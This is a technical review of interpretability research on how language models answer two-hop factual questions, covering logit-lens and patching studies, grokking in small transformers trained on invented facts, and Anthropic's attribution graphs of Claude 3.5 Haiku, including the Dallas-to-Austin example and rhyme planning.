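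At the end of "Imagine", Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the answer was right. When Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last word of the prompt at layer 16.9. They also blocked attention from the last word to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time. Combining the results with other signs, they detected information passing between the two positions in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

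This is the order a two-step lookup would produce, and it led to the hypothesis that each hop happens in a later group of layers than the one before. The decoding rates are somewhat generous, though, because for each layer they read, Biran and colleagues tried every layer of the second prompt as a destination and sampled three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model, the entity had about 96 chances to appear per layer read.

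### Running a late vector through earlier layers

The order of the hops suggests why a model might fail. If a model stores the fact about Lennon's wife only in layer 10 but does not identify Lennon until layer 15, it can no longer look the fact up.

Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call back-patching. They record the vector at one position in a late layer, run the same prompt again, insert the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the pass continue. In the example, moving the layer-15 vector to layer 8 would make Lennon available when layer 10 runs. The vector comes from the same prompt, so the researchers supply no new facts. If the model had computed the bridge entity too late, back-patching should correct some of the wrong answers.

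At the end of the first hop, they did in 32% of cases in Llama 2 13B, 57% in Llama 3 70B and 66% in the smaller Pythia model. Moving the vector at the last word of the prompt gave similar rates.

These figures count a question as rescued if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so a few rescues may be chance effects of disturbing the network. Finding the right pair also requires knowing the answer, and Biran and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a practical way to answer questions. Still, a vector that lacked the necessary information would be unlikely to yield a particular person's name so often. The experiment is good evidence that many wrong answers come from how information moves through the network rather than from missing facts.

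The evidence that the first hop happens too late is weaker. The bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers than in right ones in four of the six models, most clearly in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 versus 8.9), but slightly earlier in the other two. In the Llama models, back-patching also worked a little better at the last word than at the song title, which suggests a problem in the second hop as well as a late first hop.

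### When the bridge entity wins

In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) examined more closely how the second hop fails. Their prompts put the relations in the opposite order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The correct answer is Leopold, and the bridge entity is Maria. A model that skipped the first relation would answer Constanze, Mozart's wife.

On 568 questions in which every entity was a person, Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer highest of these three candidates in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the answer that skips a relation in only 5.3%. When the model fails on these questions, it usually stops one step short. Because the prompt never names the bridge entity, how often it ranks first is also unusually direct evidence that the model works it out.

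The cause is the word order. A transformer processes "Mozart's mother" before it reaches "spouse", so the vectors for those words are the same as in the one-hop prompt "Mozart's mother is". In the upper layers, these vectors already favour "Maria" as the next word. In the failed cases, attention copies their content to the end of the prompt at about layer 28 of 32. The last few layers use it to look up Maria's husband, which raises the score of "Leopold", but the copied content raises the score of "Maria" more.

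Yu and colleagues say that this only partly agrees with Biran and colleagues' hypothesis. The second lookup does start, though late, and the direct effect of the bridge entity outweighs it. The result also fits Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that a name retrieved as an output is in the wrong form to be the input to another lookup.

They propose adding an attention step that lets an early layer read vectors from later layers, and then running the pass again. They trained only this step, at layer 6, and left the original weights unchanged. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, with similar gains in three other models. Some of the gain may come from training on the task, since the original models had no such training. But in the Mozart example, the trained step at the end of the prompt read mainly from layers 27–30 at "mother", where Maria should be represented.

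### Middle steps and shortcuts side by side

If a model uses the bridge entity to reach its answer, the entity should be present when the model composes two facts and absent when it takes a shortcut. A different team, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, sorted questions into these two groups by the models' behaviour. If a model could still answer with part of the question hidden, they counted the answer as a shortcut. A question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is a likely candidate, because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" often occur together. They counted an answer as latent reasoning if they found no shortcut, the question had only one correct answer, and the model named the right bridge entity when it wrote out its steps.

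Of the 4,728 two-hop questions for Llama 2 7B, 1,878 went into the shortcut group and only 328 into the reasoning group. The reasoning test was stricter, so the ratio doesn't estimate how often the model reasons, but it does show that an unfiltered set of questions can be badly misleading.

Attention knockout, which stops one position from reading another, did little to separate the groups. Blocking the last position from reading the subject, such as "Machu Picchu", cut the probability of the answer by 40–50% in both groups at the layers where blocking had the most effect. The drop occurred at somewhat earlier layers for shortcuts. Both routes depend on information about the subject, so this test cannot show whether the subject position passes on "Peru" or a direct link to "Spanish".

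Applying the logit lens to the vector at the subject did separate the two groups. In the reasoning group, but not the shortcut group, the bridge entity rose almost to the top of the ranked list in the middle layers and then fell away. Yang, Sun and colleagues used this contrast to build a measure that assigned questions to the right group about 90% of the time. They had formed the groups from the models' answers, not their activations, so the agreement is informative. But requiring the model to name the bridge entity in writing also selects questions whose bridge entities are easy to recall, which may explain part of the contrast.

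### When the answer appears before the bridge

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., January 2026) made it less certain that models resolve hops in order. It extended the measurements to three- and four-hop questions, using Patchscopes on GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, with questions for which the model recalled each individual fact and also gave the right final answer. If each hop needs the result of the one before, the first bridge entity should become decodable in an earlier layer than the final answer.

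In Llama, this held less and less as the chains grew longer:

| Hops | First bridge entity, average layer | Final answer, average layer | Answer earlier | Answer later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% | 57% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% | 41% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% | 20% |

The layers are the first at which each entity could be decoded. The bridge entity was decoded at the end of the question's subject, and the answer at the last position. In the remaining questions, both entities first became decodable at the same layer.

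Liu and colleagues use the term layer-order inversion for cases where the answer appears at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. At two hops, the average order was not inverted, which agrees with the earlier work, but the answer still came first in more than a third of individual questions. At three hops, the split between the two orders was about what would be expected if the answer and bridge layers were unrelated. Inversion was clearly more common than the expected order only at four hops, where the sample was 116 questions. In GPT-J, the bridge came before the answer on average at every length, at layer 5.4 versus 9.5 on four-hop questions.

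Taken at face value, the inversion implies that the model reached its early answer without using the bridge entity. Information in a single pass never moves to an earlier layer, so an answer present at layer 4 cannot have come from a bridge entity that formed at layer 6.

This result may be misleading, because a four-hop answer should need more sequential work than a two-hop answer, yet it became decodable about six layers sooner. It is also hard to see how four lookups could fit into four layers. Patchscopes may have completed part of the computation itself, or the longer chains may have ended in answers that are easier to guess. Liu and colleagues recognise that early layers can produce common countries and cities by chance, so they repeated the analysis without the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama remained, but a guess of the right kind could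 easily survive that filter.

Shortcuts are another likely cause. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing, but Liu and colleagues did not. In Liu and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% of the four-hop questions whose facts it knew. Detkov and colleagues found that newer models answered at most 12% correctly on chains that had been filtered. Llama 3 8B is older and small, so it probably didn't reach 41% by chaining four facts.

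To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that early feedforward layers recall many related facts at once, at every position, and that attention in deeper layers then extracts the one that fits the question. They call this probabilistic recall and extraction. By the last word of a question, the words so far may be enough for the model to recall the final answer as a candidate before it has identified every intermediate entity. They compare this early candidate to an intuition.

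Their account does not remove the middle step. They write the probability of the answer as a sum over routes, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{hops}) \prod_i P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) + P(\text{direct})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct}) + \dots$$

The first term is the familiar chain, in which each entity $e_i$ follows from the previous entity and a relation $r_i$. The second is direct recall. The account no longer requires every answer to go through the first term, in a fixed order of layers. It also means that finding the bridge entity in a network doesn't show how much of the answer came through it.

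A causal test by the same team suggests that the direct route matters less in the better model. They took activations from a run in which random noise obscured the question's subject, and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, inserting them in early layers at the last few positions lowered the probability of the right answer more than inserting them at the subject did. In Llama, inserting them at those last positions had a much smaller effect, even though the final answer appeared so early in that model. An early answer that later layers mostly don't use would be a by-product that a good decoding method can easily find.

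Liu and colleagues also interpret back-patching differently. They suggest that moving a late vector into an early layer strengthens the early recall of the answer, which could happen even if the bridge entity was not resolved late. Both explanations predict the corrected answers that Biran and colleagues saw. A cleaner test would move only the bridge entity, without the rest of the late vector, which may include a half-formed answer.

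### Attention heads that carry the bridge entity

If the bridge entity forms at one position and the answer at another, some attention heads have to carry information between them. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for these heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which each have 5,120 attention heads. They used questions in five languages and kept only the questions for which the model could recall both facts but failed when part of the question was missing.

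Their method compares three conditions. For the tennis player Rod Laver, the first asks for his nationality, the second asks for the capital of the country of his nationality, and the third asks for the capital of Australia. A head that carries an inferred "Australia" should matter in the first two conditions and be less important in the third, where the question supplies the country. For each head, Kim and colleagues estimated its importance $I$ in each condition, put the estimates on a common scale $z$, and combined them:

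$$\text{score} = z(I_{\text{first hop}}) + z(I_{\text{two-hop}}) - z(I_{\text{second hop}})$$

They kept heads that scored highly in all five languages, then replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts and dropped the head if this did no harm. This left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen, about 1% of the total. They also found that separate sets of heads for particular languages had smaller effects.

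Disabling all the general heads together cut the typical probability of the right answer from about 49% to 6% on Korean questions that Llama had answered correctly. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered it only to about 46%. Across both models and the four languages other than English, disabling the general heads raised the loss (the negative log of that probability) 39 to 89 times as much as disabling random heads did.

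Amplifying the heads had the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language, and doubled the output of the general heads. This corrected 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, compared with averages of about 10% and 5% for random heads, so the models evidently had the facts they needed.

These results are strong evidence that a small group of heads matters for two-hop questions, but weaker evidence about what information those heads carry. Ranking heads by their importance on the two-hop question alone gives almost the same order as the full score, and the researchers had already dropped heads that did no harm when disabled. Damage to two-hop answers was therefore expected, and random heads are a weak baseline. A head could also pass the three-condition test by bringing general information about Laver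 to the end of the question, for later layers to turn into "Australia".

Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity only in the language-specific heads, not in the general heads, which had the largest effects. They decoded the vector of the whole layer rather than the head's output, and counted one success in several attempts as enough. A much more direct test would be to replace "Australia" with "Japan" in the general heads' output and see whether "Canberra" becomes "Tokyo". Researchers have made swaps of that kind in Claude models.

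## Small transformers trained on invented facts: from memorised answers to two-step computation

Shortcuts are hard to rule out in a large model because outside researchers rarely know everything in its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts. They write the whole training set, so they know which two-hop answers it contains and which the network can reach only by combining facts. They can also save copies of the network during training and compare its activations before and after it learns to answer new questions.

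### Generalisation long after memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed the experiment that most later work copies. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single meaningless token, and gave each entity 20 random facts, for a total of 40,000. With readable names, suppose Ana's mother is Bea and Bea's employer is Carl. The two-hop question is the three tokens "Ana mother employer", and the network has to predict "Carl".

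The network was an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2. Its training set contained all 40,000 facts individually. It also contained two-hop questions that used 95% of the facts, the practised facts, but none that used the other 5%, the isolated facts. The literature calls these two groups in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The practised facts form about 720,000 possible chains. In the main experiment, the training set included 7.2 two-hop questions per practised fact, which covered about 38% of those chains and left the rest for testing.

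After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new chains had never exceeded 9.2%. These results suggested that it had only memorised answers. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as many steps, and its accuracy on new chains of practised facts rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On chains of two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

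Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each method has to store. The network first learns to memorise, which takes about 314,000 entries (40,000 single facts and 274,000 two-hop answers). A two-step method needs at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 entries. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step and so favours the method that stores less in the long run. If this is right, stronger weight decay and more two-hop questions per fact should each shorten the delay, and both did. Enlarging the invented world while keeping the ratio of questions to facts fixed made no difference.

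However, *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports that some very small networks got stuck memorising each two-hop answer separately, although they would have scored better by composing the two facts.

### Two lookups in different layers

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to see how the trained network answers. For the patching, they changed one token of a question such as "Ana mother employer" so that the answer changed. They then copied one vector at a time from the run on the changed question into the run on the original question, and counted how often each vector changed the original answer.

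The lower layers look up Ana's mother, and by layer 5 the vector at "mother" represents Bea. The layer-5 vector at "employer" still represents the relation, and changing "Ana" or "mother" does not affect it. The layers above combine the two vectors and produce "Carl". When the network had only just memorised its training set, replacing the layer-5 vector at "mother" rarely changed the answer. Once the network could answer new chains, the same replacement changed the answer much more often.

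A changed answer shows that the vector matters, but not that it stands for Bea. Ye, Yao and colleagues used a stricter test on the same kind of network in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). They copied the vector at "mother" into the same place in an unrelated question, such as "Dan teacher landlord". If the vector stands for Bea, the network should name Bea's landlord, which neither question asked for. This almost never worked while the network was memorising, but it did later, mainly for vectors at the first relation in the middle layers.

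This is good evidence of use. It also bears on interaction, because the same vector leads to Carl after "employer" and to someone else after "landlord". But the network could also produce different answers by adding two fixed lists of scores, one from the vector and one from the relation. Suppose Bea's vector gives one point to each of the 20 entities in her facts, and "landlord" gives one point to everyone who is somebody's landlord. In a random world of this size, the right answer would tie with about two others on average, and the network would be right a little under half the time. Learned weights could break many of those ties, so near-perfect accuracy makes a plain sum less likely but doesn't rule it out.

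### Why isolated facts fail as the second step

The second lookup happens in the upper layers, and training pushes those layers to store a fact only if some two-hop question uses it as a second step. Wang and colleagues conclude that the isolated facts are missing from those layers. They checked that the first lookup still works. It produces the correct bridge entity at layer 5, but the network can't look up anything about that entity.

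Wang and colleagues tested only chains of two isolated facts. Mixed chains separate the two steps, and both Ye and colleagues and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* find the lopsided pattern that the storage explanation predicts. The latter trained a standard network for 3.5 million steps, and also a looped one that runs the same four layers twice:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
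|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

Ye and colleagues also removed particular facts from the second step of all training questions, while keeping them in the first step. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, but its accuracy on other questions did not change.

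Wang and colleagues found more support in a comparison task, where they trained the same kind of network to say which of two entities was, for example, younger. The task also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do both in the lower layers and compare the results higher up. The network did generalise to isolated facts on this task, though again only after long training. The difficulty with chains therefore seems to come from having to do one lookup after the other.

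*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* argues that the upper layers instead learn only to turn the lower layers' result into an output. When the network practises the single fact "Bea employer", its lower layers have already produced a vector for Carl by layer 5, so the upper layers never learn to get from Bea to Carl themselves. The researchers tested this by blocking attention between positions in layers 6 to 8. Blocking it from "employer" to "Bea" barely affected single facts, but blocking it from the second relation to the first cut two-hop accuracy to almost zero.

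They also report that a linear map predicts the final vector at the relation from its layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions. They take this as a sign of nonlinear reasoning in the upper layers. This result is weaker evidence than the blocking test, because in a two-hop question the layer-5 vector at "employer" doesn't contain information about Bea yet. A map from that vector alone would predict badly however the network combined Bea with the relation.

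In the most convincing test, the researchers repaired the trained network by training layers 6 to 8 further on the isolated facts, presented as pairs of layer-5 vectors (one for the entity, one for the relation) with the right answer. They added no two-hop questions containing those facts. Accuracy on chains with an isolated second fact rose substantially within 7,750 steps, a tiny fraction of the original training. The network could already form the bridge entity, and lacked only the second fact in layers where it could use it.

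The looped network needs no extra training. It uses the same layers for both lookups, so it has to represent Bea in much the same way whether she is a result or an input. The cosine similarity between the two representations (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the standard one. Balesni and colleagues suspected that large models have a similar mismatch between the two representations.

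Networks with shared layers still can't always chain two facts they have learned. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, taught new facts to such networks after they had learned to chain facts. The networks could use a new fact as the first step almost at once. When the new fact was the second step, they found the right bridge entity but still failed unless they had much more training or many more examples.

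### Decodable long before it is used

Ye and colleagues divided training into three stages. The network first memorises, then learns to answer new chains of practised facts, and finally learns to answer chains that start from an isolated fact. At each stage they applied the logit lens to the layer-5 vector at the first relation and measured how often it gave the right bridge entity.

| Stage | Bridge reached by a practised fact | Bridge reached by an isolated fact |
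|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| Answers new practised chains | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Also answers chains that start from an isolated fact | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The bridge entity was readable with the logit lens 92% of the time, even though the network could answer hardly any new questions and copying the vector into another question had almost no effect. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that this network did two-step reasoning.

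This can happen because, as in the Mozart example, the vector at "mother" is the same whether or not a second relation follows, and learning the single fact trains the network to predict "Bea" there. Reading Bea at that position therefore shows that the network has learned who Ana's mother is, but not that it uses this fact to answer the two-step question.

The agreement between vectors did change as the network began to generalise. Bea can be Ana's mother, Dan's teacher and so on, and in the memorising stage the vectors for these descriptions were scattered. They drew together as accuracy on new practised chains rose. The vectors reached through isolated facts joined the same cluster later, as the network began to answer chains that start from those facts. This makes sense if the network has to use the same stored fact about Bea's employer however it reaches Bea. Memorising each chain separately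 would not require Bea's vectors to be similar across chains.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this agreement causally. The researchers replaced the bridge vector in a training question with one for the same entity from a different single fact, and checked whether the network still gave the same answer. They also replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer, so that the network could not use an answer already stored there. At first the network rarely kept its answer. Replacements from practised facts began to work when the network began to answer new practised chains. Replacements from isolated facts began to work later, when the network began to answer chains that start from those facts. Replacing the bridge vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network was not ignoring that position.

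Even after the clusters form, the network still has to learn the second lookup. When Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same invented facts, the clusters formed early and accuracy improved more slowly.

A network can also use a bridge entity that is hard to decode. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues left out all the practised facts as single facts, but kept the two-hop questions built from them. If the network represented Bea in readable form at "mother", it should have been able to complete "Ana mother" without having seen that fact on its own. Early in training it often could, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. It was therefore probably using a form of the bridge entity that its output step could not read. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reports a similar result with trained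 probes, which failed to recover the bridge entity even in networks whose storage and pattern of errors fitted two-step composition.

This complicates a result from He and colleagues. They gave a network extra two-hop questions that used isolated facts only as the second step. Its accuracy on unseen questions rose late and steeply, as in grokking, but the logit lens did not find the right bridge entity in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. The network may have represented the bridge in a form the logit lens couldn't read. But their interpretation is plausible, because the network also failed to combine new facts with old ones, which networks with a readable bridge could partly do. Late, sudden generalisation doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a particular mechanism.

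### New answers from added lists

A network can even answer unseen two-hop questions without a second lookup. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks on single facts but no two-hop questions. The networks failed to combine the facts until the researchers also trained them to repeat each bridge entity (given "Bea", answer "Bea"). They then answered almost every two-hop question correctly in the simplest version of the task.

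Lin and colleagues show that a one-layer model can do this by addition. Each token has a fixed list of scores for all possible answers, and the model adds the lists:

$$\text{score}(x) = s_{\text{Ana}}(x) + s_{\text{mother}}(x) + s_{\text{employer}}(x)$$

The repetition exercise gives Bea's list a high score for "Bea", and the fact about her employer gives it a high score for "Carl". Training also requires Ana's list to have a high score for "Bea". Gradient descent tends to produce score tables in which similar lists share their structure, so Ana's list also gains some of the high score for "Carl". "Employer" then raises the scores of everyone who could be an answer, and Carl's ends up highest. The model therefore links Ana directly to Carl, although no training example contained both.

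This works best when each starting entity leads to only one answer. As Lin and colleagues raised the number of chains per entity from one to nine, both the additive model and a standard GPT-2 became less accurate, which suggests that GPT-2 was doing something similar. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of GPT-2's accuracy. They also brought the vector for "Ana mother" closer to that for "Bea", as a real two-step method would require.

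In the world that Wang and colleagues invented, each entity starts 400 chains, so a direct link from the starting entity to an answer would help little in answering a question. Together with the copying experiments, this makes two-step computation by far the best explanation of their trained network. A direct link is more useful when the starting entity has few possible answers, so correct answers to unseen questions are then weaker evidence of a middle step. For some closed models, such answers are the strongest evidence available.

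### From eight layers to large models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce a two-step computation in a standard transformer. Whether it does so in a large language model depends partly on how often the training text uses each fact as the second step of a chain. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* puts the minimum for grokking at about 5.4 two-hop questions per single fact, and cites a ratio of only 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions about real entities. To test real facts, its researchers had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata, centred on 100 well-connected people. Ye and colleagues, however, suppose that chains are more common than isolated facts in ordinary text. Neither paper measured the text that large models train on.

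The small networks lend some support to the earlier guess that countries make easier bridge entities than birth years because more facts depend on them. The Nadia experiment also fits the small-network results, since it put a newly taught fact first and a familiar one second, which is the mixed order that small networks can manage. These connections are guesses based on similarity, as nobody has counted how often the relevant facts occur in chains.

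Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style networks on questions of two to four hops. The training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Large models have plenty of layers, so a shortage of suitable training examples is a likely reason the ones Detkov and colleagues tested did so badly at four hops.

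The layout found in small networks may not carry over to large models. Eight layers leave room for little more than one lookup in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, while a large model could store a popular fact in several places, or combine a lookup with a direct link from the first entity to the answer. Lin and colleagues found signs of direct links when they fine-tuned pretrained models on real single facts. They gave the models prompts that left out the first relation, such as one asking where a novel, not its author, was born. On the two-hop questions that the models had learned to answer, these incomplete prompts also made the right answer more likely. The models could be using a shortcut from novel to city, or they could be inferring the author from context. Swapping the author's representation for another author's would help to decide between these explanations.

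## Dallas, Texas, Austin: an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic made the same kind of swap, replacing Haiku's representation of Texas with one of California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

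*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses an attribution graph, rather than a probe or the logit lens, to find Texas. The graph maps how features inside the model influence one another to produce one particular answer. Researchers trace it backwards from the answer, so it can reveal steps they weren't looking for. But the graph describes a simplified copy of the model, and each simplification can hide or distort part of the original computation.

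### Building the graph

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's feedforward layers. The transcoder has far more units than those layers have neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Each unit is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "capital" or the state of Texas.

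They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one:

$$f^{(l)} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)}\, x^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)} f^{(k)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $f^{(l)}$ holds the strengths of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ is the imitation of the feedforward output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises active features. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 of them active on an average token.

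Replacing the feedforward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. When run by itself, this model diverges from the original as errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded the easiest prompts.

The graphs therefore describe a *local* replacement model, fitted to a single prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this version keeps the original feedforward outputs by adding the transcoder's error back in. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which can influence features but are themselves unexplained. The local model also reuses the attention weights from the original run. With both changes, it produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

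Freezing attention also makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so a single number can describe each link. If feature $s$ has strength $f_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct routes from $s$ to a later feature $t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of the edges that reach it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning step removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, often still hundreds, and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, then manually group features that have the same role.

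### Two routes to Austin

The simplified Dallas graph has six groups of features. Three correspond to words in the prompt: "Dallas", "state" and "capital". A fourth group stands for Texas. Its features respond to topics related to the state, such as its laws and government, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. The other two groups raise the scores of possible outputs. "Say a capital" does this for capital cities in general, and "say Austin" does it only for "Austin".

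The Dallas features, with some help from "state", activate the Texas features. Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating "say Austin". Another edge runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas, so the same forward pass uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

Where Texas and "say a capital" contribute directly to the score of "Austin", their contributions add up, like the fixed lists of scores discussed earlier. Their effects through "say Austin" can depend on each other, because its features have thresholds. Suppose one of these features has a threshold of 5, and Texas and "say a capital" each contribute 3. Neither would activate it alone, but together they would, so the effect of Texas would depend on whether the question asks for a capital. With a threshold of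 2, either group would be enough. The diagram of groups and arrows looks the same in both cases.

### Inhibiting Texas and replacing it

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. After finalizing their labels and groups, they inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, and then measured the results.

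Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Haiku then named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not Texas. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku give completions that were not capitals. The model evidently works out the place and the kind of answer separately before combining them. A single stored link from the whole question to "Austin" would not require these separate steps.

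Some of the agreement between the graph and these tests was guaranteed, because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and effects on features before that layer must therefore match the graph's direct edges. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues add that they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the size of an effect less informative than its direction.

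For the replacements, the researchers ran similar prompts about other places, such as the state containing Oakland, and noted which features took the position of Texas in the graph. They then activated those features in the Dallas prompt while inhibiting Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives five examples:

| Place in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Multiplier | Haiku's top answer | Probability |
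|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt was still about Dallas, and training texts are very unlikely to link Dallas to Constantinople as its capital. This is good evidence that later layers can read whatever representation replaces Texas and find its capital. Representations of places outside the United States had to be activated much more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a computation about states. Activations that strong are unlikely in normal use, so the results for California and Georgia are better evidence of what Haiku ordinarily does.

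The replacements don't show how much of Haiku's original 98% probability for "Austin" came through Texas. Setting Texas to minus two times its normal strength changes its contribution three times as much as removing it would, which could overwhelm a shortcut from Dallas that is still working.

All five replacements kept the question about capitals, so they can't rule out that the California features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. Another experiment on Haiku varied both the operation and the word it applied to. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym", Haiku gave a word for "little" or "tiny" in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", it gave the word for "cold" in each.

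The state for "small" therefore led to "large" or "little" depending on another internal state, and the state for "hot" led to different words depending on the language. This can't be explained by each state making one fixed word more likely. The experiment shows that internal states interact, but the model didn't have to infer "small", which was in the prompt. The Dallas experiment does show inference, though its evidence of interaction is weaker. The synonym features also had to be set to six times their normal strength to have this effect.

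### A rhyme word chosen before the line begins

In the Dallas prompt, the unstated item affects the next word. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case in which an unstated item shapes a whole line. When they gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. They had expected it to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. The "rabbit" and "habit" features received input from features that represented the sound at the end of "grab it". Later forward passes can read the word features at the line break, so the "rabbit" features help make "like" more probable before Haiku writes "rabbit".

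Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words that led up to the rhyme. After "His hunger was", Haiku continued with "a powerful habit". Across 500 samples of the whole second line per condition, suppressing "rabbit" cut the share of lines ending in "rabbit" from 22% to 2%. Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" while activating a feature for "green" taken from another poem made 73% of lines end in "green". Steering towards "green" had an effect only at the line break.

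They then activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

A strong "green" feature could make the model write about green things without planning the end of the line. Some of the sampled lines fit this explanation. One reads "to him it looked green and not red", with the inserted word in the middle, and one example given as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is better evidence of planning, because those words relate to habits or rabbits only by leading up to the right noun. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words it planned.

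*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The paper counts an internal state as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce the later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning).

The models passed both tests when the plan was very short. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had features for "accountant" that led it to write "an" rather than "a". Suppressing those features made "an" less likely. When the researchers held all other features fixed, changing the "accountant" features had much less effect, so they seem to work largely by activating later features that determine the article.

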